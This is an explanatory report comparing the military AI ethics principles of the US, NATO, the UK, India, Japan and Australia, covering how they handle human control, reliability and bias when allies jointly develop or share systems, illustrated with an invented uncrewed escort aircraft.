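# How allied states reconcile different AI ethics principles in jointly developed and shared military systems

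## Why shared military AI raises a conflict of rules

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks people used to do, such as recognising objects, ranking options or steering a vehicle. Many of the states that field it are allies or partners that want to build, buy and operate it together, but each has its own rules. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which since September 2025 has also called itself the Department of War, has published principles for military AI, and so have NATO, the United Kingdom, India, Japan and Australia. The texts have much in common, but they differ on how far a person must control the use of force, how much proof of reliability a system needs before troops rely on it, and how its makers must deal with bias. A system that several of these parties share therefore comes under several sets of rules.

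Governments publish their principles but keep most details of joint programmes secret, so it is important to distinguish what a document requires, what a programme has demonstrably done, and what outside observers infer.

### What military AI covers

Much military AI is not used to fire weapons. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025), the Secretary-General's summary of views that governments sent him, mentions logistics, training, procurement and predictive maintenance (forecasting when a part will fail). It also mentions software that sifts surveillance data and supports commanders' decisions. Programs that recommend targets to an officer are not weapons either, but their output can lead to an attack.

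At the far end are autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. They predate the current interest in AI. Israel's Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). The same article cites a Ukrainian intelligence account of the V2U, an autonomous attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*).

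Militaries seldom acquire AI as a separate item of equipment. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes it as an enabling technology built into other systems. A single weapon may contain several AI components, for instance to combine sensor data, recognise patterns and navigate. A military can acquire them with a new aircraft, through an upgrade to an old one, or as software that runs across many systems. A partner may therefore find that its AI rules apply to something it bought years earlier as ordinary hardware.

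### Human control and the law of armed conflict

Officials and engineers usually describe the human role in an attack in terms of a loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, defines three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. DoD calls such weapons semi-autonomous, including "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after a person has picked the target. With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the operator takes no further part after activation.

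US policy does not use the common phrase "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the current version of the policy, pointed out that the phrase had never appeared in it. The current text, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a human must decide on each target. Many other states favour a stricter formula, meaningful human control, under which people must have real control over the use of force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from early June 2026 to update the directive and ordered a review every year, but no revised version had become public by early December. Partners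 who design a system around the American rule may therefore have to revisit the design annually.

States do not agree on what counts as an "autonomous weapon". *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that in United Nations talks in Geneva in 2025, India and Japan wanted the term to cover only weapons that can identify, select and engage a target. The United Kingdom and most others held that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" might narrow the talks too much. One partner's rules for autonomous weapons could therefore, in principle, cover a weapon that another partner's rules do not.

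What all these states do share is the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law. It imposes three basic duties on anyone who plans an attack:

- Distinction. The parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only against the military side. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law calls this the basic rule governing attacks.
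- Proportionality. Even against a lawful target, an attack is illegal if the expected civilian harm would be, in the words of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- Precaution. The attacker must take all feasible steps to spare civilians, which include checking the target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

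When software recommends targets, meeting the duty of distinction depends largely on how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Proportionality depends on whether the commander receives a sound estimate of who is near the target. Precaution depends mostly on how much time the officer has to review a recommendation, since an officer with only a few seconds to approve it can check very little.

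Shared international humanitarian law does not remove the conflict, because states disagree on what it requires of people. Bruun and colleagues report that most states in the Geneva talks endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC argued that the law already implicitly requires such control. The United States replied that control and judgment are useful guidance on how to comply, but not an existing legal requirement. India had reservations about the phrase and asked whether it would apply to design and deployment as well as use.

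### Who shares military AI, and why

States still have practical reasons to share these systems. Partners who fund one design avoid paying for several. Machine-learning software also improves when it learns from more varied examples, and an ally may have recorded terrain, ships or radar signals that the others have never encountered. The strongest reason is perhaps interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces to exchange data, use compatible equipment and act together. *Shared Responsibility*, a 2022 essay in The National Interest, pointed out that the United States fights most of its wars in coalitions, and Stanley-Lockman's *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (2021) called the American network of allies and partners an "asymmetric asset" in the competition over AI. States are also under pressure to move quickly. Goussac and Boulanin conclude from the war in Ukraine that an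 enemy can cancel an advantage in AI within months, which makes an ally's finished product more attractive than a national programme that takes years.

The six parties are related in different ways. NATO, founded in 1949, is an organisation of states that includes the United States and the United Kingdom, and its principles must mostly take effect through its members' own forces. Japan and Australia are treaty allies of the United States, Japan under a 1960 security treaty that replaced one signed in 1951, and Australia under ANZUS, a 1951 treaty that also includes New Zealand. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States concluded AUKUS, an agreement to share defence technology, in 2021.

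India is a partner without an alliance treaty, and it belongs to none of the five mutual defence arrangements that the Lieber Institute at West Point says still anchor security in the Indo-Pacific. Its main defence document with Washington is a framework that the two governments renew every ten years. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Framework for the U.S.-India Major Defense Partnership* (2025), the version signed on 31 October 2025 strengthens interoperability across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. India also meets Australia, Japan and the United States in a looser group, the Quad, whose early work on AI concerned general technical standards. No alliance joins all six parties, so the mix of rules depends on who takes part in a given project.

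### Where the rules collide

A shared system is any AI system, model or output that more than one state's forces use, whoever built it. States come to share one in three main ways.

In joint development, two or more states fund and design a system together. Their rules conflict when they have to write a single specification and one partner wants a function that another forbids. They can also conflict over details that look purely technical. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warned before NATO adopted its AI principles that governments can no longer leave ethical questions to the later stages of procurement. Developers must decide early how to label data, which data to use and what counts as an acceptable outcome. If the team labels its training images using one state's definition of a combatant, every partner receives a system trained on that definition.

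When a state buys an AI system from an ally, the conflict appears at acceptance, when the buyer must check whether a system that meets the seller's rules also meets its own. The main design choices are fixed by then, so the buyer can accept them, pay for changes or refuse the system.

The third situation arises when one state uses an ally's AI output in a combined operation. No equipment changes hands, but one state's aircrew might act on a list of suspected missile launchers produced by another state's software. The rules conflict when a state is responsible for an attack that relied on software it has neither tested nor approved. The National Interest essay asked how coalitions would manage when AI systems from different nations send their outputs to operators and analysts across the force, and doubted that existing habits of joint decision-making would suit this.

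CEPA feared that one state might field a system that another could not use, which could make a joint operation impossible. In *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, a study for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, Stanley-Lockman (2021) compared the views of several US allies and found more agreement than difference. She still expected that gaps could make allies less willing to share risk or to authorise their forces to operate together. Both were forecasts, made when the United States was the only country that had adopted principles for defence AI.

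### Four ways to settle a clash

Partners whose rules conflict can apply the strictest rule to everyone, give each state its own version of the system, accept one another's approvals, or let an objecting state opt out. They can also combine these methods. In a simple invented example for comparing them, three states share an uncrewed aircraft with four possible uses, and each state forbids one use.

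| Use | State A | State B | State C | Allowed by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Surveillance | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. Recommending targets to an officer | yes | yes | no | no |
| 3. Shooting down drones under human supervision | yes | no | yes | no |
| 4. Identifying individuals by their faces | no | yes | yes | no |

State A's permitted set is {1, 2, 3}, B's is {1, 2, 4} and C's is {1, 3, 4}. If the strictest rule on each point applies to everyone, the partners may do only what lies in the overlap:

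A ∩ B ∩ C = {1}

Each state allows three uses, but surveillance is the only one they all allow. The common rule is therefore stricter than any single member's, and a fourth partner could narrow the set of shared uses further but not widen it. The partners get one version of the system, one set of tests and clear rules about who may do what, but they give up functions that most of them consider acceptable. A state that badly wants one of these functions may build it alone. The strictest requirement also applies to proof, so if the partners measure the same thing and require success rates of 90, 95 and 99 per cent, the shared system must reach 99 per cent.

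Partners can build national configurations of a shared system, each with functions or settings limited to what one state allows. A keeps {1, 2, 3}, B keeps {1, 2, 4} and C keeps {1, 3, 4}. But the engineers must build all four functions, so each partner helps to pay for one it forbids. The limit may also be only a setting or a procedure. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone from the US company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, its operator still makes the final call on each attack. A sceptical partner will want to know who can change that arrangement, and how quickly. Testing costs also rise, because there are three versions to test and US policy requires fresh tests whenever machine learning changes how a weapon operates. On a joint mission in which every participant must be free to use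 every function, the states are again limited to the functions they share. A and B can rely only on {1, 2}, and all three states only on {1}.

Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's tests or approvals instead of repeating them. This saves time and money, especially for software that suppliers update every few months. It settles disputes about proof but not about use. If C forbids its forces to take target recommendations from software, that ban still applies even if A certifies that the software works well. Mutual recognition also makes one state depend on another's judgment. Goussac and Boulanin explain that conventional hardware behaves predictably, so others can measure and replicate a result. With machine learning, simulations and field trials give only a partial picture, and engineers often cannot explain how the system turned an input into an output. An ally's results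 therefore apply to the version and conditions it tested. If the software is retrained or used in a different climate, the state that accepted those results is relying largely on trust.

The last option is for the objecting state to abstain. It can stay out of a single use through a national caveat, a limit that a state places on what its troops may do within a coalition, or it can leave the programme altogether. If C leaves, the overlap between A and B grows to {1, 2}, but they lose C's money, data and forces, and commanders have to plan around the gap. The National Interest essay warned that unforeseen mismatches between partner forces can badly damage military effectiveness. C loses the capability and any say in the design. Abstaining is probably hardest when what is shared is an ally's output. A state can decline to fly a particular drone, but its staff may be unable to tell whether coordinates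 in a shared intelligence feed came from software that their government has never approved.

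## What the six sets of principles say, and how binding they are

All six parties set out their principles for military AI in policy rather than in treaties or statutes, and most of these texts bind only the staff of the organisation that issued them. An ally cannot enforce another state's principles in court, although partners can repeat them in an agreement. The texts still differ greatly in how binding they are. A British official who disregards a "must" in the Ministry of Defence's directive on AI breaks an order, whereas a NATO member that falls short of the alliance's principles breaks a political promise.

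### The texts and whom they bind

DoD published its principles first. In February 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted a list of five, which the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had recommended. They apply to combat and non-combat systems alike:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
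- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its data, design and documentation.
- Reliable: every system has well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: people can detect unintended behaviour, and can disengage or switch off a system that shows it.

DoD's list of principles is too short to specify who must do what. In June 2022 the department followed it with the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, which gave named offices tasks in areas such as governance, acquisition and training. It also built a Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of mostly open-source tools for finding and tracking problems in a project. The principles are most firmly established in the rules for weapons, where Directive 3000.09 requires the AI in autonomous weapons to be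 consistent with both the principles and the 2022 plan.

NATO's defence ministers adopted six principles in October 2021, as part of the alliance's first AI strategy. Five closely follow DoD's list, in places almost word for word, and NATO added the sixth, lawfulness. NATO and its members committed to meeting the principles in any AI they develop or consider deploying. The alliance cannot penalise a member that does not, so the principles take effect only when each member writes them into its own rules. NATO revised the strategy in July 2024, largely because of generative AI (software that produces text, images or code), and kept the six principles. It has published only summaries of both versions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the full texts impose further obligations.

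The United Kingdom has the most detailed rules of the six. Its Ministry of Defence set out five principles in June 2022, in a policy paper called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, and describes them as closely aligned with NATO's. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, usually known as JSP 936, turned them into orders in November 2024. It applies to all ministry staff and covers a system from first concept to disposal. "Must" marks a requirement, and "should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as possible. The rules cover target-recognition software and language models used in personnel work, but not search engines or low-risk office tools.

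Each major branch of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer and submit an annual statement of ethical assurance to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. Teams must also rate the ethical risk of each use of AI, and the rating determines who approves it. A branch can usually approve minor-risk uses itself, but critical-risk uses go to the ministry's senior leaders and occasionally to ministers. If a system presents unacceptable ethical risks, the ministry must halt development or deployment until it can manage those risks.

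The directive is less strict than this suggests. Its cover note calls much of it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because the supporting tools did not yet exist. Teams that cannot meet a requirement may adapt it after assessing the extra risk. The ministry keeps no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems, and it holds that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does. A partner therefore cannot look up whether Britain permits a given function and has to wait for Britain to assess the particular design.

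JSP 936 sets a stricter rule for AI that Britain receives from abroad than for AI it shares. When British forces use AI developed abroad, the senior officer *must* be satisfied that it meets UK policy, and has to provide a statement of assurance. When Britain shares its own AI with a partner, the officer *should* check, as far as possible, that the partner's use would be in line with that policy.

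India's Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) framework is a tool for engineers and evaluators. General Anil Chauhan, the country's most senior military officer, launched it on 17 October 2024 with the head of the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the state body that develops much of India's military technology. According to IndiaAI, a government portal, the framework's five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. The framework also includes criteria for judging a system against these principles, and separate guidelines list measures developers can take to meet the criteria.

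It is less clear how far anyone must follow India's framework. Gowri (2025), in *Indian Defence Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a paper for the Centre for Aerospace Power and Strategic Studies, concluded that India has built institutions for defence AI but no explicit, enforceable rules. India relies on its organisations' internal practices, with no statutory penalties for ignoring them. Indian officials have also described the framework's status inconsistently. The Government of India wrote in *AI in the military domain and its implications*, its submission for the UN Secretary-General's 2025 report, that India "is developing" the framework, although General Chauhan had already launched it. In October 2026 Kamaljeet Sehrawat, an Indian member of parliament, told a UN General Assembly committee that India "has developed" it, according to Prokerala's *India developing safeguards for AI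 use in defence through framework for evaluation*.

ETAI is no longer India's only text. *Killer robots, drone swarms, cyberwarfare* (Pubby, Economic Times, 17 March 2026) reported that the Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff had drawn up an AI policy for all three armed services. The policy includes lethal autonomous weapons among the key capabilities for future warfare while retaining "meaningful human oversight". Bose, in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, reviewed what appears to be the same policy and found that it stressed accountability and transparency but gave few details of timelines, budgets or ways to measure progress. It is therefore more a statement of direction than a set of checks.

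Japan's Ministry of Defense published its basic policy on AI in July 2024. The policy covers uses such as target detection, command and control, logistics and cyber security, and it committed the ministry to writing a guideline for research and development. The ministry published the *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* in June 2025. Under the guideline, project teams first classify each system. If the AI's output does not affect anything with destructive capability, the system is low-risk and the team does its own assessment. Otherwise, a panel that includes legal experts checks the concept before the project starts, and the ministry cancels any project that fails. Projects that pass count as high-risk, and a second panel examines the technology at four milestones against seven technical requirements.

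The guideline is worded only as something project teams "should comply with", but the power to cancel gives it real force. It is much narrower than the British directive. It covers the period from concept to the end of research and development, and is aimed mainly at prototypes. It apparently would not cover finished systems that Japan buys from an ally, or how Japanese forces use any system in service. For projects already under way in June 2025, the ministry decides case by case.

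Australia had a well-known text on military AI ethics for five years before it had an official one. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021), a report by Kate Devitt and colleagues for the Defence Science and Technology Group, grew out of a 2019 workshop in Canberra. It grouped the issues under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability, and gave project managers tools such as a checklist and a risk matrix. But it was research and carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the department's official position. Australian officers did not have to follow it, although foreign analysts could cite it as the Australian view.

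That changed in March 2026 with the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), which carries the previous year's date. The settings require that AI be lawful, that it adhere to five principles, and that controls be proportionate to the risk. They apply from research to decommissioning. At each stage a named Accountable Officer is responsible for the system, and the department must document every handover of that responsibility. The settings bind the department, the armed forces, two intelligence organisations and the agency responsible for Australia's nuclear-powered submarines. They do not bind the Australian Signals Directorate, which collects signals intelligence and has its own AI framework. A partner that receives AI-processed intelligence from Australia may therefore need to ask which agency produced it.

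The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is the nearest thing to a common text. It contains ten measures, several of them close to DoD's 2020 principles. Japan's Ministry of Defense counted 58 endorsing states as of December 2024, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Australia, but not India. The declaration is not legally binding, but it has shaped national rules. Australia's settings are meant to implement it, and Japan's guideline reproduces its measures in full.

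### The principles side by side

The table sorts each party's headings by subject. A dash means the party has no heading on that subject, although it may cover the subject elsewhere.

| Subject | DoD (2020) | NATO (2021) | UK (2022) | India (2024) | Japan (2025) | Australia (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | – | Lawfulness | – | – | Compliance with international and domestic law | Lawfulness (a separate requirement) |
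| Human responsibility | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Responsibility | – | Clarification of human responsibility | Accountable |
| Understanding the system | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Understanding | Transparency | Operator's understanding; verifiability and transparency | Explainable |
| Reliability | Reliable | Reliability | Reliability | Reliability and robustness | Reliability and validity | Reliable and secure |
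| Safety and the ability to intervene | Governable | Governability | – | Safety and security | Safety | – |
| Bias | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Bias and harm mitigation | Fairness | Fairness | Bias and harm mitigation |
| Effect on people | – | – | Human-centricity | – | – | Human-centric |
| Privacy | – | – | – | Privacy | – | – |

Only reliability, bias and some form of understanding appear in all six sets of principles. Part of this agreement is only in wording, because the parties differ on how much proof reliability requires and on what counts as bias.

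Some of the gaps matter little. The United States and the United Kingdom have no heading for law because both treat legal compliance as a separate and prior duty. The United Kingdom also has no heading for the ability to intervene, but its responsibility principle requires a clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life.

India's gaps are larger. Its five headings include fairness and privacy, and it is the only party with a heading for privacy, but it has none for accountability or human control. A likely reason is that the framework is meant for evaluating systems. An evaluator can examine software for robustness or transparency, but accountability belongs to the organisation that uses it. In its UN submission, India called human judgement and oversight "essential" to reducing risks and complying with the law of armed conflict. Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls for Human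 Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026) reports that India called for human oversight again at the United Nations in late November 2026. But that is a diplomatic position, and an Indian engineer could follow all five principles and certify a system without asking who controls it, so in a joint project another partner would have to raise the question.

Japan's guideline has a heading for almost everything on the list, but its checks end when research and development ends. Under the guideline, teams should involve future operators early and, once they have reduced the risks to an acceptable level, hand risk management over to military units. It does not cover how those units should manage the risks afterwards. The British and Australian texts cover use in service, so if all three states shared a system, Britain and Australia would have AI-specific rules for operating it and Japan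 would rely on its general military rules.

### What earlier comparisons found

In a 2021 study for CSET, Stanley-Lockman sorted US allies by whether their views on military AI ethics were articulated, emerging or nascent. She had to work largely from strategies, speeches and research, and her main source for Australia was the 2021 research report. NATO adopted its six official principles within months of her study. Her central finding, that the allies agreed more than they differed, fits the table above reasonably well. The finding is less secure for the United States, whose position has changed since she used it as the point of comparison.

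*The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)*, a 2023 CSET paper by Emelia Probasco and Kathleen Curlee, compared general government guidance on AI, most of it civilian, from Australia, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. All five governments emphasised accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency, but they defined these words slightly differently. Probasco and Curlee warned that small differences could have large effects on interoperability.

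The newer defence texts support the warning. Australia requires the relationship between a system's inputs and outputs to be traceable. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it can be "difficult or impossible" to explain an individual decision made by a machine-learning system, and relies on testing to show the overall level of risk. Japan asks for a record of the data, methods and algorithms that would let someone verify them later. A neural network with thorough test records but no explanation for any single output could satisfy the British and Japanese texts and, on a strict reading, fail the Australian one.

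According to the 2023 findings, privacy was a common principle in the general guidance, but among the six military texts, only India's has a heading for it.

Vocabulary can be a problem even inside one government. CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI* proposed that DoD adopt or adapt the terms then being drafted by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency. The proposal would have replaced "governable" with "safe" and "equitable" with "managing bias", and kept only "responsible" and "traceable" as specifically military terms. In 2026 DoD changed what it meant by "responsible", for quite different reasons.

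### How the United States changed course in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a new AI strategy that directed the whole department to become an "AI-first" force (Department of War, 2026). In a passage on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he barred models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. He also required models to be free of supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and told the department to write this requirement into its contracts within 180 days.

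In 2020 "responsible" described how DoD's own people should behave, but in the memo it describes the product and the terms on which a company supplies it. The model should answer objectively, and its maker should impose no limits beyond those of the law. The British and Australian principles were designed to add to legal compliance, so a system that is responsible in the new American sense may have to pass further tests in the UK or Australia.

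Other parts of the memo affect how binding any DoD principle is. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed test and evaluation, certification and contracting among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements. The 2020 principles are non-statutory and the memo does not exempt them, so the board could presumably waive steps that DoD took to implement them. The memo does not require the board to publish its decisions, so an ally might not learn of a waiver unless DoD disclosed it.

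President Trump extended the change to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies on 5 June 2026 with the memorandum NSPM-11, which is organised around adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, dismissed the memorandum's commitments to civil liberties as "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026).

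The memorandum keeps much of the older vocabulary, however. The White House requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to the 2020 principle "governable". Commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable, as they were under "responsible". "Equitable" has no direct successor, because the memorandum forbids embedding ideological bias but does not mention unintended bias. "Traceable" has no successor either, and its loss may be more awkward than that of "equitable" for a partner whose own rules require auditable data and design records.

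NSPM-11 also rescinded President Biden's National Security Memorandum-25 of October 2024 and its associated guidance. That guidance presumably includes the framework published alongside the memorandum, which listed prohibited uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for high-impact ones. Biden's memorandum had also told DoD to study the joint development and shared use of AI with selected allies. NSPM-11 contains no such order and mentions allies only once, in an instruction to the Secretary of State to work with them on threats from foreign AI and share findings as appropriate. The President also ordered a classified annex on sensitive issues within 90 days, so a partner can no longer assume that the published texts contain all the rules governing the American side of a shared system.

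### Whether the 2020 principles still apply

The five American principles probably still apply, in a weakened form. Neither Hegseth's memo nor NSPM-11 mentions or repeals them. The public version of Directive 3000.09 still refers to them, so formally, AI in an American autonomous weapon must be consistent with them.

DoD's AI ethics principles now rank lower than they did. Hegseth instructed DoD's Chief Digital and AI Office to ensure that all existing AI policy guidance aligns with his memo, and NSPM-11 directs agencies to bring their policies into line with the President's. Where an older principle and a newer order conflict, officials will almost certainly follow the order. The conflict is sharpest over "equitable", since an official could read some measures against unintended bias as ideological tuning. "Reliable" and "governable" are less at risk because NSPM-11 repeats much of what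 they require.

The uncertainty also affects US allies, because they have built on the 2020 text. NATO's principles borrow its language, and Japan's ministry recommends DoD's Responsible AI Toolkit as one way for project teams to check the technical requirements, including the one on fairness. These texts do not depend legally on DoD, and Japan can keep using the tools whatever DoD decides. But if DoD withdrew or rewrote the tools, allied engineers would be working to a standard that their American counterparts no longer used.

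### Revisions due

The update of Directive 3000.09 that NSPM-11 ordered is the revision that matters most to partners. If it drops the reference to the 2020 principles, the clearest rule applying those principles to weapons will be gone. NSPM-11 also called for a new policy on AI governance across national security systems by early September 2026.

Other parties may also revise their documents. The UK Ministry of Defence promised to review JSP 936 at least every two years, which made a review due in November 2026. Australia's settings may change as technology and government policy develop. In Japan, the most important changes may come from the government's plan to revise its three main security documents, the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program, by the end of 2026. All three date from December 2022, before Japan's defense ministry had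 an AI policy or guideline, and new versions could change the plans that both were written to serve. The ministry calls its guideline a "living document" and has said that it may revise the ban on lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement if international discussions lead Japan to a different view.

A joint weapons programme can easily outlast several versions of these texts. Partners who cite one another's principles in an agreement therefore have to decide whether they mean the version in force at signature or the one in force when the system enters service.

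## Human control: what each rule demands of the same machine

None of the six parties' published rules requires a person to approve every shot, but all of them give people some role in controlling military AI. The wording varies, and some of it governs how engineers design a weapon, while some governs only how troops use it.

### The operative words

| Party | Formula | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
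| DoD | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Design, testing and use of weapons with autonomous functions |
| NATO | "appropriate levels of judgment and care", with clear human responsibility | Development and use of any AI |
| UK | "context-appropriate human involvement" | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets |
| Japan | No lethal weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement | Research and development |
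| Australia | An Accountable Officer chooses the model of human control | Each AI system |
| India | "Human judgement and oversight" | Use of military AI |

U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires engineers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it does not define "appropriate". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Instead, it sets conditions that weapons must meet. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. A weapon must also finish its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off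 or get further input from an operator.

NATO's phrase is closer to DoD's 2020 principle "responsible" than to the weapons directive. It applies equally to personnel software and missiles, so it sets no specific test for weapons.

The British formula is more specific and calls for context-appropriate human involvement. The Ministry of Defence presents this as the way to achieve "meaningful human control", according to a 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion. Under Britain's 2022 policy paper, this involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand.

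Of the six, only Japan's formula rules out a category of weapon, and its prohibition takes effect earliest because it applies to research and development. In the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani* (2025), the minister gave predictability for businesses as one of the two aims of the research guideline. A company can therefore learn before starting work that Tokyo will not fund a certain function.

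Australia's policy leaves the choice of control model to the Accountable Officer for each system. Two similar systems may therefore have different control models, and a partner cannot tell from the policy alone which one applies.

India's formula applies to the use of a weapon, while Japan's applies to its development. India's *UNSG Submission* applies the phrase to "the use of AI in the military domain" and argues that any regulation should deal with applications and use, not with the technology or its components. An Indian official could therefore accept code in a shared aircraft that a Japanese official could not help to write.

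### One escort aircraft, three modes

Suppose that the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Australia and India jointly develop an uncrewed jet that carries missiles and escorts crewed fighters, and that other NATO members plan to fly it. It has three modes:

- Approval mode: a person approves each engagement.
- Supervised mode: the aircraft selects targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
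- Unsupervised mode: nobody takes part after launch.

The aircraft is invented and no government has ruled on it, so the table gives inferences from the published texts.

| Party | Approval mode | Supervised mode | Unsupervised mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD | Permits | Permits, with senior review for most attacking missions | Permits after senior review |
| NATO | Permits | Leaves to members | Leaves to members |
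| UK | Permits, subject to assessment | Permits, subject to assessment | Leaves open; depends on limits set before launch |
| Japan | Permits, subject to review | Probably permits, subject to review | Forbids if lethal |
| Australia | Accountable Officer decides | Accountable Officer decides | Accountable Officer decides |
| India | Permits | Permits | Leaves open |

All the parties could accept approval mode in principle. DoD classes an aircraft with only this mode as a semi-autonomous weapon. It may find, track and rank targets, and even time the shot, as long as an operator decides which targets to attack. The directive lets the operator select a group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general type of aircraft. If the operator could approve "all enemy fighters in this area" at once, the software would be choosing the individual targets and DoD would have to treat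 the aircraft as autonomous. The engineers therefore have to design the display to show particular aircraft or formations.

An operator's approval may mean little if the operator has two seconds to decide and no sensor image. That approval still keeps the aircraft in the American semi-autonomous category, but a British assessor, who must consider the context, might reject the arrangement.

In supervised mode, whether the escort needs senior review under the American directive depends on its mission. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised weapons that attack only equipment, not people. The escort could defend a crewed fighter against a sudden or massed attack without senior review, and it could also defend other uncrewed aircraft. If its crew sent it to hunt enemy radars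 in the same mode, it would need both rounds of approval. The partners would therefore have to write the permitted missions into the design documents, because the same software can need approval for one mission but not another.

Supervision fits India's word "oversight" and is one of the forms of involvement that Britain accepts. Japan's refusal concerns weapons with no human involvement, so a supervisor who can really intervene probably satisfies it. Whether the supervisor can intervene is partly a matter of arithmetic. Say the aircraft announces each target T seconds before it fires, the radio link takes d seconds, and the operator needs t seconds to check one target. If n targets appear together, the operator can check them all only if:

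n × t + d ≤ T

With 20 seconds' notice, a 2-second delay and 8 seconds for each check, there is time to check only two targets (18 ÷ 8 = 2.25). If the aircraft announces three, it will fire at one that nobody has checked. These numbers are invented, but any real system has its own. A partner that cares about real control could ask for a limit on simultaneous engagements, which none of the six formulas includes.

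The parties differ most over unsupervised mode. DoD does not forbid it, but the aircraft would need both senior reviews, and a commander would exercise judgment before launch by choosing the mission, area and duration. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The defensive exemptions would not apply because they cover only weapons with a supervising operator. An aircraft that only jammed enemy equipment could use a separate exemption for non-lethal force.

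Japan could not help develop the mode if it were lethal. Counting the commander's launch of the aircraft as human involvement would make Japan's refusal meaningless, since somebody launches every weapon. A version that shoots only at drones is harder to judge because it is unclear whether Japan would call it lethal. Britain would probably judge the mode by its limits on time and area, and might accept ten minutes over open sea but not a whole day over a populated coast. India's formula could permit the mode or rule it out, depending on whether "use" ends at launch.

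### What the engineers would have to build

The partners could lock the unsupervised mode for some customers, but the kind of lock matters. DoD exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode intended for autonomous operation. An American aircraft with a usable unsupervised mode would need the review even if its pilots intended to fly it only in approval mode. A software lock would not address Japan's refusal, which concerns development rather than use. The safest arrangement is probably to have another partner fund and write the unsupervised functions as a separate module, and to leave it out of the Japanese aircraft.

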